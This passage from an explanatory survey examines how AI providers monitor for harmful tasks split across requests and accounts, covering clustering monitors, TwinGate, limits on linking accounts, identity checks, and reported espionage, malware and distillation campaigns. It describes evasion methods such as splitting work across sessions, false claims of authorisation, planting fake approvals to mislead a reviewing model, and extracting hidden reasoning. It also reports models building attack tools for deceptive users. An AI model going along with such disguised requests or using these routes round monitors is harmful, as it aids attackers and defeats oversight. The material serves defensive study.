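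DecompBench uses a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed as its comparison. This model attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none, which shows that the tasks are hard for a small model from 2024. By 2026, attackers had better open models, such as GLM-5.3, which completed 53% of the split tasks. Someone who ran GLM-5.3 on their own hardware would face no provider's monitor, and if they also removed its safety training, they might not need to split the task at all.

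This limits what monitoring by a commercial provider can prevent. Such monitoring matters most for tasks that the best commercial models can do and open models can't, and researchers have to reassess which tasks those are with each new release. A provider may also offer faster hardware or better tools than an attacker could set up alone, which Brown and colleagues count as a further source of uplift.

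### The cost to honest users

Pramod and colleagues allow a false positive rate of 10%, which is far higher than a provider with millions of users could accept. They warn against treating their high AUCs as a sign that the monitors are ready to screen real traffic.

False alarms would fall more heavily on people who work in virology, network security or fraud prevention, because their everyday requests resemble pieces of an attack. The buffer that Brown and colleagues propose could make this worse over time. After 400 requests, the monitor evaluates a user by the 30 that look most suspicious, and a security engineer's 30 may look alarming even if the other 370 make their job obvious. The proposed response is also severe. The system denies all further requests from a flagged user, so an honest engineer flagged by mistake could lose a tool they work with rather than a single answer.

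The benchmarks probably understate this problem. The harmless tasks in Pramod and colleagues' data often begin with the same research step as the harmful ones but lead to an ordinary result. *FragBench* uses harmless tasks such as system administration, compliance audits and course preparation. A security tester hired to send phishing emails to a company's own staff would be a harder case, because the tester might send the same requests as a criminal, in the same order.

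Reading more of the conversation would not help a monitor tell an approved tester from an attacker, because either could claim to have permission. The tester's contract is with the company, not the provider, so the provider would have to check it separately. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers verify users' identity or payment details more strictly, mainly to make it harder for blocked attackers to return under new accounts. The same checks could help an approved tester avoid a block, but honest users would have to give up more personal information.

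## One campaign spread over many accounts: monitoring that compares users

Keeping a record of each user's most suspicious requests does little good if an attacker opens ten accounts and uses each one sparingly. Brown and colleagues measured this problem in 2026 with AI agents working on hacking challenges. When all the steps of a disguised task passed through one conversation, a standard monitor caught nearly every attempt, with a modest false positive rate. The same monitor caught only about a fifth of the attempts when the attacker spread the steps over separate accounts. It usually caught the single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, but the distributed attacks could complete almost the whole break-in before being caught.

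Brown and colleagues therefore built a stateful monitor that compares records from different accounts as requests arrive. Speed matters because a monitor that detects the campaign a week later can't stop it.

### From a single request to a cluster

A standard monitor first reads each new request, along with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the same text into an embedding. The stateful monitor keeps earlier requests in clusters with similar meanings, and it compares the new embedding with the centre of each cluster. It multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products, and a higher total means a closer match. If the best match reaches a threshold, the request joins that cluster and the cluster's centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.

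The monitor keeps a buffer of each cluster's earlier requests, ranked by suspicion and without exact duplicates. It lets most new requests through at this point. It calls a language model only if the new request scores high, though not high enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious entries from other sessions. To check the second condition, the monitor adds up the k highest scores in the buffer and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires k entries above a minimum score, so that one alarming request can't trigger a review of the whole cluster.

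The language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. It is instructed to give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one.

A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough here. One cluster, about a company's login server, has its centre at (0.8, 0.6). Another, about spreadsheets, has its centre at (−0.6, 0.8). A request joins a cluster if the match is at least 0.85. Account C now sends a request with the embedding (0.96, 0.28):

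Login server: 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936

Spreadsheets: 0.96 × (−0.6) + 0.28 × 0.8 = −0.352

The request joins the login cluster. (A request with the embedding (0, 1) would match the two centres at 0.6 and 0.8, so it would start a cluster of its own.) The login cluster's buffer now contains four requests:

| Account | Request | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| C | Check which of these passwords still work | 0.55 |
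| A | List the services running on the server | 0.50 |
| B | Explain why the server accepts an outdated protocol | 0.45 |
| D | Reword the message on the login page | 0.10 |

Suppose the standard monitor refuses a request only if it scores at least 0.8, and a cluster goes to review when its three highest scores add up to at least 1.4. Account C's request raises the total from 1.05 to 1.50, so the language model reads the entries together, although none of them would have caused a refusal on its own. The total triggers a review instead of an automatic refusal because three employees moving their company to a new server could produce the same entries.

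### Why the monitor does not cluster everything again

Sorting all stored conversations into new clusters each time a request arrives would be too slow for live traffic. Anthropic's Clio clusters past conversations in batches, which is also too slow for this use. With N stored conversations and d numbers in each embedding, comparing every pair takes about dN² multiplications, or a thousand trillion for a million conversations and a thousand numbers per embedding. Comparing only the new request with all N conversations takes dN, or a billion. Comparing it with M cluster centres takes dM, or a million if there are a thousand clusters.

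Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

O(1) is the time the standard monitor takes, which doesn't depend on the number of clusters. The term dM covers the comparisons with the cluster centres, and M log M covers sorting the results. C is the time the language model's review takes, and q is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise. Since q is nearly always 0, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor alone, and the noticeable delays fell mainly on the remaining 1%.

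### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed 50 distributed attacks with records of harmless coding agents and web chats. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

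| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With a looser threshold and the larger background, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 4.30%. The standard monitor caught as many only at a false positive rate of 9.01%. The stateful monitor also cut the time to detection by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of this reduction comes from catching more campaigns, because the measure counts a missed campaign as running to its end. The standard monitor in this comparison caught only 68.3% of campaigns.

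The false alarms are still a serious problem. One of the larger streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A false positive rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the number of harmful ones.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the stateful monitor keeps a smaller advantage as harmless traffic grows. At the settings in the table, recall falls for both monitors, but the gap between them does not clearly narrow. It is 6 to 12 percentage points with the smaller background and about 11 with the larger one. Larger clusters can also cause false alarms. If one harmless request in 1,000 scores above 0.5, a cluster of 100 harmless requests will probably contain no such requests, but a cluster of 10,000 will contain about ten, enough to trigger a review in the example above with no attacker present. Even in the larger test, about 1%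 of conversations belonged to an attack, which is far more than a provider would expect in real traffic.

The harmless traffic was also easy in one respect, because it came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks. The test policy treated the hacking challenges as forbidden. According to the reviewing model's instructions, this policy can block legitimate defensive work.

Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a model from 2025, to judge requests. Newer monitors are better at judging a single session. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a detector that reads a model's internal computations caught about 20 percentage points more harmful passages than a language model that read the text. Better scores would also help the stateful monitor, which starts from them, but nobody has measured how much of its advantage would remain.

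### Two months of deliberate attacks

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, which a real attacker could not.

The monitor had two weaknesses. First, renaming files or rewording a task could split a campaign between neighbouring clusters, leaving neither with enough evidence for a timely review. The monitor now assigns each request to a set of related clusters. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms that harmed honest users. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

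The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it was not designed to. People trying to trick a model tend to reuse variants of the same prompt, even after switching accounts, and the variants fall into the same cluster. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which attackers planted false approvals or classifier results to mislead the reviewing model. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation the rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

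This finding depends on attackers repeating themselves. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise each task can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### TwinGate: matching requests without knowing the sender

The buffers hold text from different customers' conversations, labelled by session. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that treats all traffic as one anonymous stream. It uses no stored text and no information about the sender, so it has to recognise related requests by their content.

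Ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to this task because they group requests by topic, and the parts of one plan may have little in common. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, to place parts of the same harmful goal close together. Their dataset contains 8,681 harmful goals and 250,625 harmless ones, which the same models split into parts. Training pulls the parts of each harmful goal together and pushes harmless requests away from them. It doesn't pull harmless requests towards one another, so they stay spread out. The training data also includes each original harmful goal, which gives its otherwise unrelated parts a common point to move towards.

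A second encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, represents the literal meaning of each request. When a request arrives, TwinGate first uses this encoder to check whether it means nearly the same as an earlier one. If so, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision, which prevents popular harmless questions from forming suspicious groups. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to find the closest earlier request and blocks the new one if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

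A single match is enough to block a request. In one test, requiring two matches lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. The first part of any plan gets through because it has nothing to match. On average, the first block came between the second and third parts.

On goals absent from its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful goals, while blocking less than 0.2% of harmless requests. It reduced the success rate of an automated attack from about 99% to 9%. The rate rose to 16% when the attacker reworded every part, and to 18% when the attacker also knew the encoder's weights. Failed attempts help the defence because they stay in its memory, so later attempts can be matched against them. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Brown and colleagues, who counted refusals in whole agent conversations.

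TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four GPUs, several times as many as the larger filters it was compared with. Memory is a tighter limit. One 40-gigabyte GPU holds about 6 million requests, and at that rate, that many would arrive in about an hour. An attacker could wait for the first parts of an attack to drop out of memory before sending the rest.

TwinGate merges similar old requests into one entry so that it can keep records for longer. Detection remained effective when the database had room for 25% of all traffic, but began to weaken at 15%. For a service with 100 million requests a day, 25% of one month's traffic would be 750 million entries, which would fill about 125 such GPUs for each encoder's database.

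TwinGate also can't determine whether two matching requests came from the same person. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a plan to burn down a house for the insurance money is split into questions about overloaded circuits, outdated wiring and the heating of electrical cords. An electrician might ask about overloaded circuits, and a worried homeowner might ask about outdated wiring.

### The same traffic with and without an attacker

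Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on TwinGate, argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better analysis of requests cannot solve this problem. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of code, and the three pieces together make a harmful tool. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers on their own computer, or three strangers might each need one piece for their own work. The requests, accounts and times would be identical in both cases.

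A monitor that sees only this traffic must treat both worlds the same way, even if it makes some decisions at random:

| Monitor's decision | One person behind the accounts | Three strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Allow A, B and C | The attack succeeds | Everyone gets an answer |
| Block C | The attack fails | An honest user gets no answer |

More computation doesn't help, because embeddings, clusters, a stronger language model's output and even the draft answers are all derived from the same requests, so they are the same in both worlds. Looking at one interaction at a time can miss a harm, but here even the complete set of interactions isn't enough to tell whether there is one, because the harm depends on who ends up with the answers.

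The argument holds only if the provider has no evidence linking the accounts. Evidence such as a shared payment card would help the monitor tell the two worlds apart. The argument also requires that honest users ask for the same pieces. If only an attacker ever wanted C, the provider could refuse it without turning away honest users.

### What protection costs honest users

Sun and colleagues calculate how many honest users a monitor must refuse to stop attacks. They assume that the attacker's request for each piece is equally likely to be any of the requests for it. Suppose that, alongside the attacker, honest users request A 20 times, B 8 times and C 15 times. Denying any one piece stops the attack, so the cheapest choice is to deny B to everyone and refuse 8 honest requests. Doing this half the time would refuse 4 on average and stop half the attacks. For any number of tasks, the lowest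 possible rate of successful attacks is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

In this formula, B is the average number of honest requests the monitor refuses, and D is the sum of each task's lowest count (8 in the example). In the researchers' data, D was 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests, so stopping every attack would mean refusing about 17.5% of the honest users who asked for the same pieces.

A monitor can refuse far fewer honest requests if honest users are recognisable. If they keep using the same long-standing accounts while attackers use new ones, the monitor can refuse new accounts one piece the attack needs. In the researchers' data, this stopped every first attempt while refusing only 0.8% of the matching honest requests.

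Retries remove much of this advantage. With up to R attempts per piece, the lowest possible success rate becomes

max(0, 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β]))

where β is the share of honest requests refused and d is the share of honest users the monitor must shut out to stop every attack. With β at 1% and d at 0.8%, no attack succeeds on a single attempt. The rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The reason is that honest newcomers also retry, so shutting out each of them uses up more of the permitted refusals.

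This result depends on how the provider counts the harm to honest users. If it counts the people who never get an answer, rather than the requests it refuses, R drops out of the formula. A provider willing to refuse the same honest person sixteen times could then keep its protection.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. In simulations, attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time when the attacker kept using whichever approach had got through most often, compared with 47.2% when the attacker never adapted.

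### Testing the limit

To test these predictions, the researchers used 91 programming tasks in a local sandbox. Two commercial models refused each whole task, the attacker's own model could not complete it alone, and a commercial model answered every piece when asked separately. Language models wrote the 11,393 matching honest requests, and the researchers ran the resulting code to confirm that each answer did the same job. They also added 1.5 million ordinary requests. A monitor could refuse at most 1% of the matching requests and 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

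| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Matching honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic monitor within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Knows exactly what each request provides, with one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Same knowledge, with a separate record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Also knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row comes from a companion test on other tasks, in which the attacker used a new account for every request. Together, the last three rows show that understanding the requests is not enough. A monitor with one record for everybody blocks the last missing piece no matter who asks for it, while a monitor with a record for each account never detects an attacker collecting more than one piece.

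The ten policies included adaptations of TwinGate and of the monitor by Brown and colleagues. Neither adaptation blocked any attacks within the limits. This is weak evidence against the originals, because the adapted TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens of each request and the other adaptation relied on a judge model with 2 billion parameters.

The benchmark also assumes that attackers' requests look exactly like those of honest users. The researchers rotated the role of attacker evenly among the matching requests, so the wording could not give the attacker away. The tests therefore show what happens when this assumption holds, but not how often it does. The people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor did not look exactly like honest users, because they kept reusing their prompts.

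Whether refusing these harmless requests is acceptable also depends on whose requests the provider counts. In one of the researchers' traffic mixes, matching requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. Refusing a quarter of them would affect about 0.016% of all harmless requests, less than a tenth of the 0.2% ceiling for TwinGate. A provider that looked only at its overall false positive rate would find this acceptable, even though one in four requests from the programmers who needed those pieces would be refused.

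Real traffic can show how much honest users resemble a coordinated group. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) mixed real ChatGPT conversations with invented campaigns in which 50 accounts asked questions to copy a model's abilities. Ordinary users can look coordinated too, for example when many students ask about the same homework. So a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign's accounts look more coordinated than any honest group active that week.

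Khilar's detectors caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of the 17 test weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. But the attackers' 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts being monitored. When that share was 2.5% or less, no detector combined good recall with an acceptable false alarm rate. Honest groups that tested a model from ten accounts set off the detectors about as often as the campaigns did.

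### What identity checks would change

A forerunner of these monitors, which Chen and colleagues built in 2019 to detect attacks on image classifiers, already relied on new accounts costing money. When it detects an attack, the provider closes the account. One standard attack triggered 288 detections on average before it succeeded, and another triggered 6,377. If a new account cost one dollar, the first attack would cost about $288.

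*Blacklight* (2020) argues that this detector clears its history after each detection and flags only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still get through. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), later detectors of this type cut the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%. These attacks are easier to detect than a task split across many requests to a language model, because an image attack needs many variants of one picture, while the parts of a split task don't have to resemble each other.

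If reliable identity checks limited each person to one account, a separate record for each account would also be a record for each person. The monitor in the fourth row of the table would then have the information it lacked, and Isak and Dressman's assumption that an attacker uses only one user ID would hold. The checks would also limit retries, because a blocked attacker could not return under a new account.

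Providers have begun to introduce such checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to show a physical government ID and take a live selfie to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the 8 July policy change concerned a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Checking accounts after they are flagged does little against a campaign in which every account looks harmless, but a check before access to a powerful capability would apply to all of the attacker's accounts.

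OpenAI requires organisations to verify an ID before they can use its advanced models through the API, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to the Wallstreetcn news article *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. An attacker who wanted ten verified organisations within 90 days would need IDs from ten people.

Those documents, or the finished accounts, may be for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that advertises TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track what it costs to verify a fake account by phone. They found that the price is almost as low for the US and UK as for Russia, but far higher for Japan and Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Stricter checks can therefore make fake accounts more expensive without ending their sale. Identity checks also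 can't stop several real people from pooling their answers.

A provider may not need to identify every user to find a campaign. When Khilar gave a detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts by looking for others whose requests shifted in the same direction. The test was easier than real monitoring would be, because Khilar also gave the detector the campaign's size and chose its threshold with hindsight. Still, a payment card or an ID that connects some of the accounts could give a monitor a starting point that the requests alone don't provide.

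## Espionage and model copying: campaigns pieced together from logs

Investigators of real campaigns usually have more evidence than the requests alone. When one account looks suspicious, a provider's staff can search for others linked to it and read the stored requests together. Nearly everything the public knows about these investigations comes from the providers, so outsiders can check only part of it.

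### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The company spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group pursued about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

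A human operator chose a target. The attackers' program then divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. One instance might scan a network while another tested whether a password worked. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate by itself, because real security testers do the same things.

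The attackers' program tracked the whole attack and combined results from many sessions. Claude also wrote notes on each stage, so the operators could resume after a break or hand the work to someone else. The attackers therefore had a complete record of the campaign, while each instance of Claude had information only about its own task. Anthropic said the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but did not explain which signal led to it or how the company connected the accounts.

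Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic based the estimate on the volume of requests and their pace, which at times reached several per second. This is strong evidence of automation, but the percentage is hard to measure because "tactical work" has no obvious unit and Anthropic could not see what the attackers did without Claude.

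The attackers also had to check Claude's results. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery.

Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise (traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can look for in their own records). Anthropic also named no victims, quoted none of the attackers' prompts and gave no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. It had good reasons to protect the victims, but without these details, readers could not confirm the number of break-ins, the degree of automation or the attackers' identity. The company also has a commercial interest in the report's closing advice that security teams try AI for defence.

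### Three campaigns from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and lists indicators for many of them. In three of these cases, an analyst who saw only a single session or account would have understood the campaign poorly.

The first involved an Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. The developer used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with one user, and divided the projects into ordinary web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over later, smaller sessions, though Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those. The agents tested on DecompBench showed a similar gap between whole and split tasks. A monitor that kept a separate record for each account would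 also have had the evidence split across 16 records.

In the second case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. It used one instance of Claude to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work so that no single session fully revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group fired a test rocket, then returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

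The third case was a propaganda operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but they all used the same AI agent platform, and the same operating instructions appeared in every workspace. The workspaces' memory files included banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Anthropic also found that at least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of the group's political wing.

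In that case, the content of the sessions linked accounts that technical data did not link. Similar content is weaker evidence of central control than technical links are, since independent supporters could follow the same manual. Anthropic considers central direction likely, partly because the users mentioned an approval committee, but it could not verify how much control there was.

Other campaigns left more obvious evidence. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts but used the same program to request 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts at a time.

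Linking can also bring in accounts with no harmful activity. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, the company bans every account it can link to the people responsible. That stops them from moving to a spare account, but a mistaken link would cut off an innocent user.

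### Logs from the attackers' machines

Programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of users' prompts on the computers where they run. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, a security research group, published a study of such logs from attackers' machines. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs show what people asked for and received, whether or not the provider noticed.

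Simple tricks were enough for most of the attackers. Many claimed to own the system they were targeting, or described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws). Others split risky work over several sessions and files. The clearest example in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) is Hephaestus, a toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 numbered playbooks. No agent had the whole objective. Cisco Talos adds that the makers of Hephaestus replaced openly malicious verbs with neutral ones, which would also weaken any monitor that ranks requests by how suspicious each one looks.

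In another case, an actor asked for software that would flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test defences on home networks. The model asked some questions and then built it. Later messages suggested that the actor controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

Attackers can also make a false permission carry over from one session to the next. Mascellino describes a fraud operator who told a model to treat all targets as approved in advance, an instruction that affected every later session. A safeguard that retains nothing from earlier sessions would have to detect the same false claim in each new one.

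The logs are better evidence about the models' refusals than about the providers' monitoring. If a provider reviewed an account and banned it a day later, the earlier prompts and replies would still be on the attacker's computer. The sample also includes only people careless enough to expose their logs, although some were highly skilled.

One advantage of logs from an attacker's machine over a provider's own records is that they can include several companies' tools. Cisco Talos saw one actor abandon a model with safeguards for an uncensored one, which completed the task, whereas the first model's provider would have seen only that the actor's requests stopped.

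### Copying a model with permitted questions

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that secretly collect a competitor's answers, against its terms. Each question may be one that any customer could ask, such as how to fix a program or solve a maths problem. The collection is valuable because it contains many good answers, so the provider has to detect the volume of questions and the coordination behind them.

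Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of running such campaigns. In a June letter to two US senators, reported by TechSpot, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. Its September report covered seven Chinese companies. The table gives Anthropic's figures, in which an "exchange" is one request and its reply.

| Company | Disclosed in 2026 | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
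|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
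| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges in the February disclosure, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

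Large totals can look modest in each account. The June figures for Alibaba cover 45 days, so the average account sent

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 requests a day

An ordinary user could easily send that many. At the campaign's later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged about 860, which is a lot for a person but not for a company's software. A per-account limit low enough to catch the first pattern would therefore also block many honest customers.

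### How Anthropic linked the accounts

One signal was the repetition of similar prompts. Anthropic's example is a prompt with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is unremarkable, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

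Other evidence connected the accounts to particular companies. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

Resellers make these campaigns harder to piece together. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accused companies used proxy services that buy access elsewhere through many false accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic reported in September that some of the accounts in Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The total for each company therefore depends on how well Anthropic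 separated the traffic within a shared network.

### A technique that needs two sessions

Some campaigns tried to collect Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, because the steps a model takes towards an answer are valuable training data. To protect the reasoning, Anthropic's API returns a coded reference to it, called a thinking signature, which lets a later request use the same reasoning without revealing it.

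According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way around this. They sent a question, saved the signature from the reply, then supplied it in a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. The first session would look like ordinary use because the extraction happened in the second. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would reveal the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

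Anthropic has since made the reasoning harder to recover and less useful to copy. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, and new API accounts using one newer model can't change the messages that came before that reasoning. Neither measure requires linking accounts, so both also work against a company whose accounts Anthropic hasn't found.

### Customers who received Claude without knowing it

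Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Auditors look for this kind of substitution when they test whether an API serves the model it names. DeepSeek selected requests from users of certain programming tools, so an auditor who sent plain test prompts might have received replies only from DeepSeek's own model.

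The relayed requests gave Anthropic information about people who had never chosen to use Claude. One user uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in the Chinese city of Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Other users exposed working passwords and companies' internal documents. These details helped Anthropic show that the requests came from real customers, but its investigators had to examine private material to find them. Anthropic described some of that material publicly without naming the individuals.

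### What the logs show and what Anthropic infers

Anthropic can see the requests, replies, timing and account details in its logs, but it has to infer from several clues which company is responsible. It says it has high confidence in these attributions, but has not published the logs.

Anthropic must also infer what each company did with the answers. For SenseTime, another of the seven companies, the evidence is fairly direct, because Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the answers to train three versions of its Qwen models, but it does not show how much the models improved as a result. In February, Anthropic attributed the rapid progress of Chinese companies "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. A count of exchanges can't establish that, since the companies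 also had their own data, engineers and methods.

The broader danger is also hard to judge from the logs. Anthropic argues that copied models lack its safeguards. It reports that a distilled model in its own research could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about them. The September report contains no measurements from that research. If the finding is right, a provider can't prevent this harm just by filtering out dangerous questions.

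### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected US accusations that Moonshot had used American models to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with a short introduction by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The second argument is a fair reply to anyone who treats distillation itself as theft, but not to the charge that companies used false identities and stolen payment cards to get access.

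Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers outside the dispute also had doubts, with some pointing to the lack of evidence for distillation and others to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report later added much more detail about Moonshot's traffic but did not measure how much that traffic contributed to Kimi K3. Moonshot could therefore have copied answers from Claude and also made real advances of its own, which would make both sides partly right.

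*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) is a sharper response, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In it, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, described the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper by publication. Tian is not neutral either, because Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.

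Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. It competes with the companies it accuses, and its February disclosure used the cases to support export controls on advanced chips. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) linked the dispute to investors' doubts about how well the company can protect its lead. By September, Anthropic was planning to go public that autumn, as WDBO noted. Fortune (2026) also recalled Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which makes its complaint about others taking its work less sympathetic. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but it is a good reason to let an independent auditor examine the logs, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement that protects customers' data.

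### Why these cases give no detection rate

Calculating recall requires knowing how many campaigns the provider missed. Researchers who test monitors on simulated attacks know this number because they launch the attacks themselves. A provider's report covers only the campaigns it found, and Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new.

Growth in the figures is therefore hard to interpret. DeepSeek's total rose from over 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure to over 12.1 million in 14 days of July. DeepSeek may have copied far more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting the copying, or both.

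An independent set of cases could give a rough estimate of how many campaigns a provider misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside researchers find 20 campaigns on attackers' machines and the provider had already caught 5 of them. Its estimated recall is 5/20, or 25%. If it caught 40 campaigns altogether, the estimated total is 40/0.25, or 160. This assumes that the researchers and the provider find campaigns independently. But an attacker who exposes logs online is probably careless in other ways and easier for the provider to catch too. The true recall would then be below 25%, and the true total above 160.

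The disclosures don't include a false positive rate. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company doesn't say how many people in its other investigations turned out to have done nothing wrong.

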